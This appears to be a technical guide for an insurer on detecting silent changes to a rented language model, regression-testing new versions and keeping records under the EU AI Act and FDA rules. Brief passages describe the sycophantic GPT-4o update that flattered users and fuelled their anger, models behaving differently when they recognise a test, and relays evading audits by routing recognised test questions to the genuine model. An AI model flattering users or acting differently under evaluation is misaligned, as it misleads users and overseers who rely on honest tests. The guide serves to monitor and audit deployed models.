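Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small open models. They trained the models further, deleted weights or added random noise to the weights, in steps from tiny to drastic. They measured each detection method by its AUC, the chance that it gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

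| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing, which compares whole answers | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

The intervals for the first two methods overlap, so the overall AUC for log-probability tracking is not clearly higher than for the algebra questions. Its advantage is clearer for very small changes. Log-probability tracking reliably detected the deletion of about one in a thousand weights, while the algebra questions reliably detected deletions only when about one in 16 weights was removed.

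The difference in cost is clear. The $0.14 a year covers one request an hour at GPT-4.1 prices, with each test reusing earlier replies. Ten new requests an hour would cost about $1.40 a year, which is still negligible for an insurer.

The researchers also monitored 189 real endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months, and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three involved models whose weights anyone can download, which users might expect to be the most stable. The researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, but none confirmed one. Lambda and Nebius replied they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

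These 37 are therefore well-founded suspicions, and the estimated rate could be too high or too low. The researchers found no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years of tracking OpenAI's models, but that is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year. Their alarm rule was also strict enough to miss small changes.

The main obstacle is that most providers don't return log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues reached 710 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers, and only 164 (23%) returned them. Providers can also restrict access later. In September 2025, OpenAI began rejecting requests made through OpenRouter for fewer than 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models, which makes each request more expensive. An insurer that wants to use this method should ask for log probabilities before signing a contract.

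Sending the letter "x" also can't reveal a change to the insurer's own prompt, because the test request doesn't include that prompt. The insurer could add a second request that contains the full prompt and a settled claim, and track the log probabilities of "approve" and "refuse".

### Tests that need only text

When a provider returns only text, the insurer has to infer from that text whether the model has changed. Much of the research on this concerns relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. A relay can charge for an expensive model and secretly use a cheap one. The insurer can use some of the same tests on its provider by comparing new answers with those saved at approval.

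Gao, Liang and Guestrin's model equality testing compares two sets of complete answers to the same prompts. It counts the positions where two answers have different tokens, then checks whether answers from different sets differ more than answers from the same set. The test can flag any systematic change in wording, including one caused by a new temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words.

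*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) checks a model's identity by asking about facts that the model only just knows, such as the height of an obscure tower. The genuine model almost always repeats the same figure, which may be wrong, while other models tend to give different ones. The researchers collect more than a hundred such questions for most models, ask the genuine model again to measure how often its answers change, and set a cautious upper limit on that rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer to about 3 of 224 questions (1.3%), which puts the upper limit at about 4.4%. A relay that claimed to serve this model would fail the test if 16 or more of its answers (about 7%) did not match.

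*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that asks a model to choose at random from a short list, such as colours or numbers. Models strongly favour certain options, and these differ from model to model. If the genuine model picks blue in 700 of 1,000 answers and the relay picks it in only 20 of 50, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The audit asks five such questions 50 times each, tests each set of answers against a stored reference, and combines the five p-values so that one revealing question can outweigh four uninformative ones.

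The remaining test looks for a relay that swaps models on only some requests. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, run their own copy of the advertised model and measure how surprising each of the relay's answers is to it, where an improbable token counts as more surprising:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

An honest relay may use a different temperature, which shifts all the answers together. The researchers first adjust for this by finding the temperature at which the scores balance around zero. They then count the answers with z above 3. The test raised an alarm when this count exceeded a threshold, which ranged from five to eight out of 200 answers across their four set-ups.

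| Test | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | All 60 complete substitutions under varied settings, according to Fang and colleagues; no detection of 10% substitution, according to Mei and colleagues | 1 of 16 with unchanged settings; 29 of 30 under varied settings |
| Facts the model barely knows | 155 of 155 complete substitutions; 95% power once the relay swaps 15% to 55% of requests, depending on the models | 0 of 16 with unchanged settings; 0 of 30 under varied settings |
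| Choices from a list | More than 99.5% correct decisions for each of the four models examined | Set at 5%; often far higher when settings change |
| API-TAIL | For 10% substitution, power of at least 69% in 13 of 16 cases; 0%, 33% and 42% in the others | At most 6.9% on any of 26 honest endpoints |

The results for model equality testing contradict each other because the studies used different thresholds. Fang and colleagues used one that ordinary changes in settings could exceed, so the test caught every substitute but also flagged nearly every honest relay. Mei and colleagues raised the threshold until honest relays passed, but the test then missed substitutes that answered only a tenth of the requests. Both groups, like Chauvin and colleagues, were comparing rival tests with their own, so the insurer should try a test on its own model before trusting the published ranking.

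Some of the other figures should also be read with care. A test with no false alarms in 16 trials could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to 17%. Miao and colleagues' 99.5% is an average over 16 cases for each model, 15 substitutions and one honest case, so the honest case could have a false-alarm rate of up to 8% without pulling the average below 99.5%. API-TAIL did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. On long answers from one platform, its power against that substitute never exceeded 7%, even when a quarter of the answers came from the old release. This is the weakness that should worry the insurer most, because its provider is most likely to confuse or swap successive releases of one model.

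Whether an alarm about changed settings is false depends on what the insurer wants to know. If it wants to know whether a relay is cheating, a new temperature is irrelevant and an accusation would be unfair. But the insurer approved a particular model with particular settings, and the temperature can affect its claims. Miao and colleagues' test is suited to detecting such changes because it is very sensitive. After slight changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a shorter limit on answers, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of audits, but other models often failed. With more intrusive instructions, such as a request for a different answer format, DeepSeek's model almost never passed.

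The insurer rents a closed model, so it can't run API-TAIL, which requires a copy of the weights. It could run Miao and colleagues' audit every day for at most about $18 a year, based on their reported cost of $0.003 to $0.048 per audit. If it buys access through a relay, it could add Fang and colleagues' test, which costs $0.67 per audit for GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model they tried. They tested 28 endpoints on six real relay platforms and found seven that didn't match the advertised model's answers, six of them sold as Claude. A hidden prompt might also explain a mismatch, so they don't claim to know the cause.

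A dishonest relay can defeat any of these tests if it recognises the test questions and sends only those to the genuine model. Fixed questions are the easiest to recognise, which is a good reason to replace them regularly. The tests are also unlikely to detect a fault as rare as Anthropic's initial 0.8%, because only one or two of 200 requests would go to the wrong server.

### How many false alarms to expect

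A 1% false-alarm rate sounds low, but an hourly test runs 8,760 times a year:

24 × 365 × 0.01 = 87.6

Even if the model never changed, the insurer would get about 88 false alarms a year. If real changes happen at the rate Chauvin and colleagues observed, the insurer would investigate roughly 100 false alarms for each real one. The people who receive these alarms would probably soon stop reading them.

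Consecutive tests may share most of their data, for example when each compares the last 24 replies with the 24 before. The average is then still 88, but the alarms arrive in clusters. Five alarms in five hours may all come from one odd batch of replies, so they don't count as five separate pieces of evidence.

The standard correction divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year of hourly tests to 5%, the insurer would need a p-value below 0.05 ÷ 8,760, or about 0.0000057. With ten replies from each period, the test could never raise an alarm. There are only 184,756 ways to divide 20 replies into two groups of ten, and swapping the two groups gives the same S, so the p-value can't be lower than 2 ÷ 184,756, or about 0.000011. Eleven replies from each period would be just enough, but the software would have to try hundreds of thousands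 of divisions each hour.

Testing less often is simpler. A daily test at the 1% level gives three or four false alarms a year, and a one-day delay matters little if the insurer would otherwise find out about the change from a monthly audit.

The insurer can also have the software confirm each alarm by immediately collecting new replies and testing again at the 1% level. A false alarm then requires both tests to raise an alarm by chance, so false alarms fall to 8,760 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.88 a year, about as many as real changes. If each test catches a real change 90% of the time, the pair catches it 81% of the time, but if the change lasts, the software can test for it again an hour later. The second test must use entirely new replies, since reusing the first set would mostly repeat the same chance result.

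Chauvin and colleagues used a stricter rule on real endpoints, reporting a change only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This makes false alarms very unlikely, but nobody knows how many real changes it missed. They also compared each day's replies with those of the day before, so a change introduced over several weeks might never produce a large enough jump. The insurer should therefore also compare current replies with the ones it saved at approval.

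For small, lasting changes, Chauvin and colleagues suggest trying a CUSUM chart, a method from 1954 that adds up evidence over time. One version is:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + z − 0.5)

Here z is how many standard deviations the latest reading is above its normal average. The total tends to fall back towards zero when readings are ordinary and to rise after a lasting shift. Suppose the insurer takes an hourly reading and raises an alarm when the total passes 8. If the readings are independent and normally distributed, a false alarm occurs about once every two years, and the chart detects a lasting shift of one standard deviation after about 16 hours. Testing each reading separately at the 1% level would detect the same shift after about 11 hours on average, but would raise about 88 false alarms a year. Real readings don't fully meet these assumptions, so the insurer should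 first run the chart for a few weeks without acting on it and adjust the limit.

### What to do after a confirmed alarm

A real change may be harmless. On one endpoint that Chauvin and colleagues monitored, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the provider's software converted numbers into text. New hardware can also shift log probabilities slightly without changing any verdict. A sensitive test will detect many such changes, but its p-value doesn't show how much they matter, because with enough replies even a tiny difference can have a very low p-value.

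The person who receives the alarm should start with the insurer's own prompt and settings, because these are the quickest to check and easiest to restore. If they are unchanged, the next step is to ask the provider, although Chauvin and colleagues' experience suggests that it may not answer. Meanwhile, the auditors can rerun settled claims to check whether the recommendations have worsened, which they need to know before deciding whether to accept the new version.

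## Deciding whether to accept a new model version

If the insurer reruns settled claims only after an alarm, the changed model has already been advising on customers' claims. It is better to test a new version before using it, but the insurer can do this only if the provider lets customers choose their version. Some providers offer both a general model name, which always points to the latest version, and a dated name, which stays with one version until the provider retires it. The insurer should use the dated name. Even then, the provider can change its serving software or hardware, so the insurer still has to watch for unannounced changes.

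### Writing the requirements first

Chishti and colleagues propose three tools for deployers. A "production contract" sets out how the model must behave, with measurable thresholds. A regression suite is a fixed set of test cases, grouped by type of risk, that the deployer reruns after every change. A "compatibility gate" then compares the results for each group with the thresholds, and any violation triggers a review before the new version goes live. In their example, a tool that writes database code must pass more than 95% of its tests, put every answer in the right format and produce no security violations.

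The insurer should write its thresholds before it sees any results, because a manager who already wants the new version can find an excuse for almost any failure. Its suite might contain 500 claims whose right outcome the auditors have settled:

| Risk | Claims | Example requirement for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts on ordinary claims | 250 | Fixes at least as many as it breaks |
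| Wrong refusals of large claims | 100 | Auditors review each new wrong refusal before release |
| Worse results for second-language claims | 100 | Fixes at least as many as it breaks |
| Influence of remarks that should not count | 50 | A remark changes the verdict on at most one claim |
| Unreadable output | All 500 | The claims software can read every answer |

Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, recommend testing borderline cases, unsafe or adversarial inputs, and earlier failures that someone fixed by rewording the prompt, because the rewording may not work on a new model. The *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) calls for rerunning the tests after any change of provider, model version, prompt or retrieval method, and after major updates to the documents the model draws on. For the insurer, a new policy wording would count as a major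 update. The new answers can be worded differently from the old ones, but they must not introduce factual errors or break other constraints.

When the model and the prompt change together, nobody can tell which caused a difference. Badagi and colleagues advise testing the new model with the old prompt first, then changing the prompt in a separate run. A model that fails with the old prompt may do well with a better one, so the insurer shouldn't reject it after the first run. But staff who reword the prompt until the suite passes may be fitting it to those 500 claims. The auditors should keep a second set of recent claims that the prompt writers never see, and use it for the final test.

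The choice of test cases can matter more than their number. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) studied language models that repaired programs after a change in the software those programs depended on. An automatic gate that used typical inputs accepted 41% of the wrong repairs, compared with 6.5% when it used one input that exercised the documented change. The insurer should likewise use the provider's release notes to choose test cases. If the notes mention more caution on medical topics, the auditors should add injury claims to the suite. However, release notes for hosted models are often too general for this.

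Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, as Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Evaluation Differential*, so the test claims should look exactly like live ones.

### A trial with 25 prompts

Chishti and colleagues tried their method on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. They wrote 25 programming prompts in three groups (authentication, data validation and structured output) and ran them by hand in the web interface. Authentication and database functions were mostly stable from model to model, but structured output varied. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python, Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata, and some models added explanations to answers that should have contained only code. Any of these changes could stop other software from using the answer, as could the quotation marks that GPT-4 put around its code.

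The trial is reasonable evidence that a deployer can write such requirements and find violations with modest effort, but very weak evidence about how often updates cause harm. The seven models differ in size and price, so many of the differences are between products, not between successive versions of one product. The web interface doesn't show exact version identifiers. The researchers give no pass rates for the three groups, and they chose their thresholds by intuition. With about eight prompts in a group, one failure lowers the pass rate to 88%, so every prompt must pass to meet a 95% threshold. They also didn't use the gate to accept or reject an update to a working system, so nobody knows whether it would have prevented any harm. They name the choice of test cases and thresholds as open problems.

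### Counting what the new version fixes and breaks

As in the 200-claim test, the auditors add mistakes from past audits until the suite has 100 claims that the current version gets wrong and 400 that it gets right. Suppose the new version gets 45 of the 100 right but 30 of the 400 wrong. Accuracy on the suite rises from 80% to 83%, but the new version makes new mistakes on 6% of all the claims.

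Each of the 30 is a negative flip, a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, give a simple example. Asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen 2.5 chose the expected answer, the blue whale, and its successor Qwen 3 chose the howler monkey. They calculate the rate from the cases that the old version got right:

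Negative flip rate = right answers that became wrong ÷ all answers that were right before

For the insurer, this is 30 ÷ 400, or 7.5%. *AgentDevel* (2026) bases its release decisions on the same two counts: cases that go from pass to fail and cases that go from fail to pass.

Because both versions decided the same claims, the right statistical test is a paired one, such as McNemar's:

Statistic = (fixed − broken)² ÷ (fixed + broken) = (45 − 30)² ÷ 75 = 3.0

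The corresponding p-value is about 0.08. The formula leaves out the other 425 claims because they don't favour either version. The 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from a fall of 0.4 points to a rise of 6.4. The result is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't establish an improvement.

The suite result may even be misleading about how the new version would affect the insurer's customers. At the rates in the suite, the new version would get wrong 690 of the 9,200 recommendations that are now right each month and correct 360 of the 800 that are now wrong, so wrong recommendations would rise from 800 to 1,130. The new version looked better on the suite because the suite contains so many of the old version's mistakes, and a different model can hardly do worse on those. The true increase could be smaller, since the auditors may also have chosen unusually difficult claims for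 the other 400. The suite is good for finding particular failures, but the insurer needs a random sample of claims to estimate the error rate.

The results for each type of risk also need a separate check. Suppose 14 of the 30 broken claims are among the 100 second-language claims, where the new version fixes only four. The paired statistic for this group is 5.6, with a p-value of about 0.02. This violates the requirement, but it could still be due to chance. If the insurer tests four groups at the 5% level, a new version that is as good as the old one will fail at least one test about 19% of the time. The auditors should test more second-language claims before they reject the version, and the insurer should not use it for those claims in the meantime.

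### Running both versions several times

Running each version only once can create false flips. Suppose the right decision on a borderline claim is to refuse it, and the model does so in 60% of runs. Two runs of the same version would then look like a negative flip 24% of the time (0.6 × 0.4). The auditors can estimate this effect by running the old version twice. If the two runs differ on 20 of the 500 claims, about ten of the 30 apparent breaks may be due to chance.

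In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) ran small open models ten times on each of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but 306 questions got reliably better and 254 got reliably worse. Cacioli counts a shift of two answers in ten as reliable, which is too lenient for borderline questions, where chance often produces such a shift. But half of the changed questions shifted by nine or more answers in ten, so most of these changes were probably real. Qwen 3 did worse in law but better in the other three subjects, whereas a newer version of Llama did worse in physics.

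For the Llama models, Cacioli also compared the ten runs with a single run of each version. The single runs missed 42% of the questions that the repeated runs classed as changed, and 25% of the changes they did show were within normal variation by Cacioli's rule. These percentages depend on that lenient rule and on models much smaller than the insurer's, but the case for repeating the runs is strong. Cacioli finds that three runs per question are enough for an average reliability of 0.90, where 1 would be perfect. This average is high partly because most questions were always right or always wrong. The insurer could run every claim three times and the inconsistent ones ten times.

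Some failures should never happen, such as a refusal that cites a clause missing from the customer's policy. If the auditors see none in 300 independent runs, the true rate could still be close to 1%, because a version with that rate would produce 300 clean runs about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049). At 10,000 claims a month, a 1% rate would mean 100 such refusals. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate after n clean runs is 3 ÷ n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 runs. Running 30 claims ten times each provides less evidence than 300 independent runs, because a model that handles a claim well once will probably do so again.

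### Trying the new version on live claims

The next step is a shadow run, in which the new version receives copies of live claims but handlers see only the old version's advice. A two-week run gives the insurer about 5,000 claims in their normal mix, which the suite can't provide.

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a conceptual paper on judging whole AI systems by their benefits, costs and risks, propose a simple statistic for comparing versions:

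D = cases where the two versions give different outcomes ÷ all cases

If the new version breaks and fixes live claims at the rates found in the suite, D will be 10.5%, or 525 of the 5,000 claims. The insurer can calculate D without knowing the right decisions. But D doesn't distinguish a fix from a break, and Abbas and colleagues say that a value above zero is not itself a failure. D also misses changes in content when the type of outcome stays the same, such as when both versions refuse a claim, one for a slow leak and the other for an unpaid premium. Abbas and colleagues' examples of outcomes are answering, abstaining, escalating and authorising an action. "Approve" and "refuse" are both answers on that list, so the insurer has to count them as separate outcomes.

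The auditors can also use the disagreements to choose which files to open. The verdict is either "approve" or "refuse", so whenever the versions disagree, exactly one of them is right. Files on which they agree can't affect the comparison. Suppose the auditors check 200 of the 525 disagreements without seeing which version gave which verdict, and the new version is right on 69, or about 35% (95% interval 28% to 41%). It would have to be right on half of them to match the old version, so the insurer should reject it. A random sample of 200 from all the files would have contained only about 21 disagreements, too few to be sure.

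One possible compromise is to adopt the new version but send the old one any claims where the update is likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one, known as a negative flip. Sheng and Lu tested this on pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They tried to predict negative flips from signals such as the new model's confidence or how far its output had moved from the old model's. No signal worked best for every task and update. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence ranked flips above other cases 82% to 85% of the time, but only when the researchers already knew that the old model was right. Without that knowledge, the figure fell to 59% to 63%, where 50% is guessing. When they sent the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model, only one of the three examples they discuss showed a clear gain, of 1.8 points. In the other two, losing some of the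 new model's correct answers largely cancelled out the benefit of repairing flips. Many of these signals also require access to the model's internals, which the insurer doesn't have.

If a version passes the shadow run, the insurer can release it to two of its 25 handlers for two weeks. They will decide about 400 claims, and at the old error rate of 8%, the system would give wrong recommendations on about 32 of them. A rise to 10% would add only eight errors, too few to distinguish from chance. This stage is better for finding problems that nobody thought to test for, such as letters that confuse customers or answers that take too long to load.

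The insurer should also be able to restore the old version together with its prompt and settings, and should practise doing so before the release. It should decide in advance what would trigger a rollback and who can order one. A rollback doesn't correct decisions that handlers have already made, so the auditors need a list of every claim that the new version advised on.

### The update OpenAI released despite a warning

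OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o was sycophantic, even though it went through a much larger testing programme than any insurer could afford. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. GPT-4o was then a main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The offline evaluations, which use stored test material, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Staff had discussed sycophancy as a risk, but the release process included no evaluation for it. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' doubts because users had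 responded well. It now says this was "the wrong call".

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. Among other changes, the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI's A/B tests also count. A model that has learned to please people will probably do well on such a test. The insurer would make a similar mistake if it judged a new version by how often handlers accept its recommendations.

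OpenAI also reports that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have caused the problem. Changing one thing at a time, as Badagi and colleagues advise, helps locate a fault, but the insurer still has to test the final combination.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, problems with the model's behavior were clear, and that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The insurer handles about 500 claims in one working day.

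OpenAI has since promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. That seems right for a product with so many users, but OpenAI's account doesn't include how often testers doubted updates that turned out to be fine. The insurer could let any auditor's doubt delay a release until someone has turned it into a test. For example, if two auditors find the new letters harsh, other staff could compare 50 pairs of old and new letters without knowing which is which.

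### When the provider retires the old version

Badagi and colleagues report that providers retire model versions within 12 to 18 months of general release, so the insurer will have to go through this procedure about once a year even if it doesn't want a new model. After the retirement date, it can't go back to the old version or run it on new claims.

While the old version is still available, the insurer should run it several times on the suite and on a few thousand recent claims, and save the outputs. It should start testing the replacement at least three months before the deadline, so that there is time to try a second candidate if the first one fails. The contract should require enough notice for this.

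If the replacement fails only on second-language claims, handlers can decide those 500 claims a month (about 20 each) without a recommendation. If it fails generally, the insurer can test a model from another provider or one with downloadable weights, which it can keep running unchanged for as long as it likes. Until a model passes, the insurer should go back to handling claims manually. This will be slow and expensive, especially if the insurer has cut staff since introducing the model, and managers will be tempted to relax the thresholds as the deadline approaches. If they make an exception, they should record which requirement the new version fails, how many customers this is likely to affect and when the exception ends.

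### Measurements that a new version makes out of date

A new version also makes the insurer's earlier measurements of reliance and explanations out of date. The 35% catch rate for planted errors measured how well handlers spotted the old version's mistakes. The new version might make only 600 errors a month, but if they are harder to spot and handlers catch only 15% of them, handlers will accept 510. They accepted 520 with the old version, so hardly any more customers would get the right decision even though the model would be much more accurate.

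The tests of explanations also covered only the old version. The new version may base its decisions on different factors, or give the same kind of reason when something else determined the decision. The insurer also needs to replace the saved outputs it uses to detect unannounced changes, or the detector will keep flagging the approved update as an unannounced change.

Some measurements remain valid when the model version changes. Handlers gave their first answers in the 200-claim test before they saw any advice, so those answers don't depend on the version. The auditors' settled decisions also remain valid as long as the policy wording has not changed.

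Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a strict rule for AI agents in financial institutions. When the provider releases a new version of the underlying model, the institution must suspend every affected agent, discard its baseline, build a new one and reinstate the agent only after it passes validation again. They allow no exceptions for agents in the two highest of their three risk tiers, and they also require revalidation after a prompt change. Their evidence comes from a simulation that used artificial data and didn't test whether the rule prevents harm or what the suspensions would cost.

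Suspension makes sense if the provider has already replaced the model. An insurer that controls the date can avoid suspension by preparing the new baseline before the switch. The shadow run provides a new error rate and new saved outputs, and the auditors can test explanations on the same claims. Reliance is harder to measure because handlers don't see the new version's advice during a shadow run. They should repeat the 200-claim test with the new version's recommendations before the release, and the auditors should plant the new version's mistakes in live work during the first months after the release.

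### How regulators treat planned changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices get some changes approved in advance by submitting a plan for them. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes what the plan should contain for devices that use AI. The manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Under the U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices*, a change consistent with an approved plan needs no supplemental application. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses that the manufacturer must follow the plan exactly and that any deviation requires a new submission.

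*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how Fibresolve, a system that helps diagnose a lung disease, was updated under such a plan. The new version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity (the share of sick people it classifies correctly) and specificity (the share of healthy people it classifies correctly). The manufacturer also had to check that the new version did no worse than the previous one in subgroups of patients. This is close to the insurer's procedure, since both set thresholds in advance and check each group separately.

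Such plans are still uncommon. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 28 of the 168 AI devices that the agency authorised in 2024 had one. They also suit manufacturers that control their own models. A company that rents a model can't describe in advance what the provider will change, only how it will test the update.

The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements) after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A provider can therefore avoid a new assessment for an update by planning for it in the initial one, much as under the FDA's scheme. The main difference is that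 the FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale, whereas providers carry out the assessment themselves for most of the uses listed in Annex III.

It is often hard to tell whether replacing one model version with another counts as substantial. A small rise in accuracy probably would not, but the 14 broken second-language claims might if they meant the system no longer met the Act's requirements. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think tank report from June, notes that the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on the question.

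As datalawgy explains in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a deployer can take on the provider's obligations by substantially modifying a high-risk system or by changing another system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. A bank that replaces the model inside a purchased credit-scoring tool should therefore ask the tool's provider whether the original assessment covered such a change. Neither the EU rule nor the FDA's is likely to apply to the insurer's claims model, so the insurer uses its own written plan to decide which updates need a full test.

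## Keeping records that match the running system

A written update plan is useful only if the insurer can later tell which version advised on which claim. The insurer needs several records for this, because no single document covers the model, the system around it and the individual decision.

### Six documents and what each leaves out

| Document | Who writes it | What it is for | What it leaves out |
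|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | The model's developer | Summarises intended uses, test results and limits | The insurer's prompt, policies and staff |
| System card | The model's developer | Reports tests of the model and its safeguards before release | Performance on insurance claims; later changes |
| Technical documentation | Provider of a high-risk system | Lets authorities check that the system meets the law | What happened in a particular case |
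| System record | Deployer | Lists everything the deployer approved, with baselines and owners | Individual decisions |
| Change log | Provider for the model, deployer for its own prompt and settings | Records what changed, when, and who approved it | Changes that nobody announced or noticed |
| Decision log | The deployer's software and the handler | Allows someone to reconstruct one decision | Whether the decision was right |

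Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 as a short document to accompany a trained model, with test results for different groups of people. Large laboratories now publish much longer documents, which OpenAI and Anthropic call system cards. Free Systems' *Model Cards* indexes 28 such documents from nine laboratories, for models released between April 2025 and September 2026. It lists the card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words, or about two hours' reading. The results it highlights concern advanced mathematics, unfamiliar games, scientific work and business processes. The business process results are the closest to claims handling, but the insurer still can't get an error rate for burst pipes from them, because OpenAI hasn't tested the insurer's prompt on the insurer's policies.

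The insurer's own system record, which can be two pages long, has to fill that gap. It should list the model's dated name, the prompt, the settings, the documents the software can fetch, the approved uses, the error rate and catch rate measured at approval, and the person who can suspend the system. It should also include a saved copy of the provider's card, since the provider may replace the one on its website.

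### Reconstructing one claim a year later

Suppose the handler refused the burst-pipe claim on 9 March 2026, and the customer's lawyer writes in March 2027 to ask what happened. The insurer needs at least seven fields in its decision log to answer.

| Field | Entry for this claim | Question nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model identifier | Dated version name and settings | Did the approved version give this advice? |
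| Date and time | 9 March 2026, 10:42 | Did this happen before or after a known fault or change? |
| Prompt version | Prompt 14 | Had someone told the model to refuse when in doubt? |
| Retrieved sources | January 2026 policy wording, the customer's letter, the plumber's report | Did the model misread the report, or never receive it? |
| Output | "Refuse", with the full text | What did the model advise, as opposed to what the handler decided? |
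| Explanation shown | The paragraph on gradual leakage, as it appeared on the screen | What did the handler see when she decided? |
| Handler's action | Accepted after 40 seconds without opening the plumber's report | Did a person really make this decision? |

With all seven fields, an auditor can work out most of what happened in a few minutes. The approved version and prompt were running. The software had supplied the plumber's report, which contains the word "burst", so the model had the evidence and misread it. The handler then accepted the refusal without opening the report. The insurer should pay the claim, add it to the regression suite, and search the log for other refusals by the same version on the grounds of gradual leakage.

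If the log had no field for retrieved sources, the auditor could see that the model gave gradual leakage as the cause, but not whether it had received the plumber's report. If the software never fetched the report, an engineer has to fix the search, and a better model might make the same mistake. Fixing the search would not help if the model had the report and misread it.

Some of these fields are labels, such as "prompt 14", and a label is no use if someone later edits the text it refers to without changing the label. The insurer should keep every old prompt and policy wording, and store a hash of each beside its label. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file, and changing even one character of the file almost certainly changes the code. The auditor can recalculate the hash in 2027 to check that the stored text is the one the model received.

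The log also has to store the output itself, because the inputs may not be enough to reproduce it. By the time someone asks about a claim, the provider may have retired the version that processed it. Even if that version is still available, it may give a different answer when a borderline claim is run again.

The seven fields often come from different programs. The software that calls the model has the model's version, the search software has the list of documents it fetched, and the claims software records what the handler clicked. The simplest remedy is for the insurer to give each recommendation a number and have all three programs record it.

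### Record duties under the AI Act

The AI Act divides record-keeping duties for high-risk systems between the provider and the deployer. Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market or into service, and to keep it up to date. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 11* lets small and medium-sized companies, and now also somewhat larger "small mid-caps", give the required information on a simplified form that the Commission must create.

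The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the documentation to include the system's version and its relation to earlier versions, the accuracy for particular groups of people, test reports dated and signed by the responsible people, and the plan for monitoring after release. The documentation must also cover relevant changes "made by the provider". A bank that changes the prompt of a credit-scoring tool therefore can't assume that the provider's documentation will include the change, so it needs its own change log.

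The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after release. For a credit-scoring tool, Article 12 specifies these purposes but not which fields to log. A provider could plausibly comply with a log that omits the handler's action, so the bank should check which fields the log includes before it buys the tool.

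Article 18 requires the provider to keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service, as the software vendor Fluxpoint Studios notes, but the minimum for logs is much shorter. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs*). Article 26(6) sets the same six-month minimum for deployers, and AAI Institute's *Record keeping* adds that other legal requirements may also apply. Six months is a poor default wherever people have longer than that to complain. If a bank kept the system's documentation but deleted everything else after six months, it would have no record of a refused borrower's application when she complained a year later.

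Nobody has to comply with these five articles of the Act yet, because the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028. Even then, they probably won't cover the insurer's claims model.

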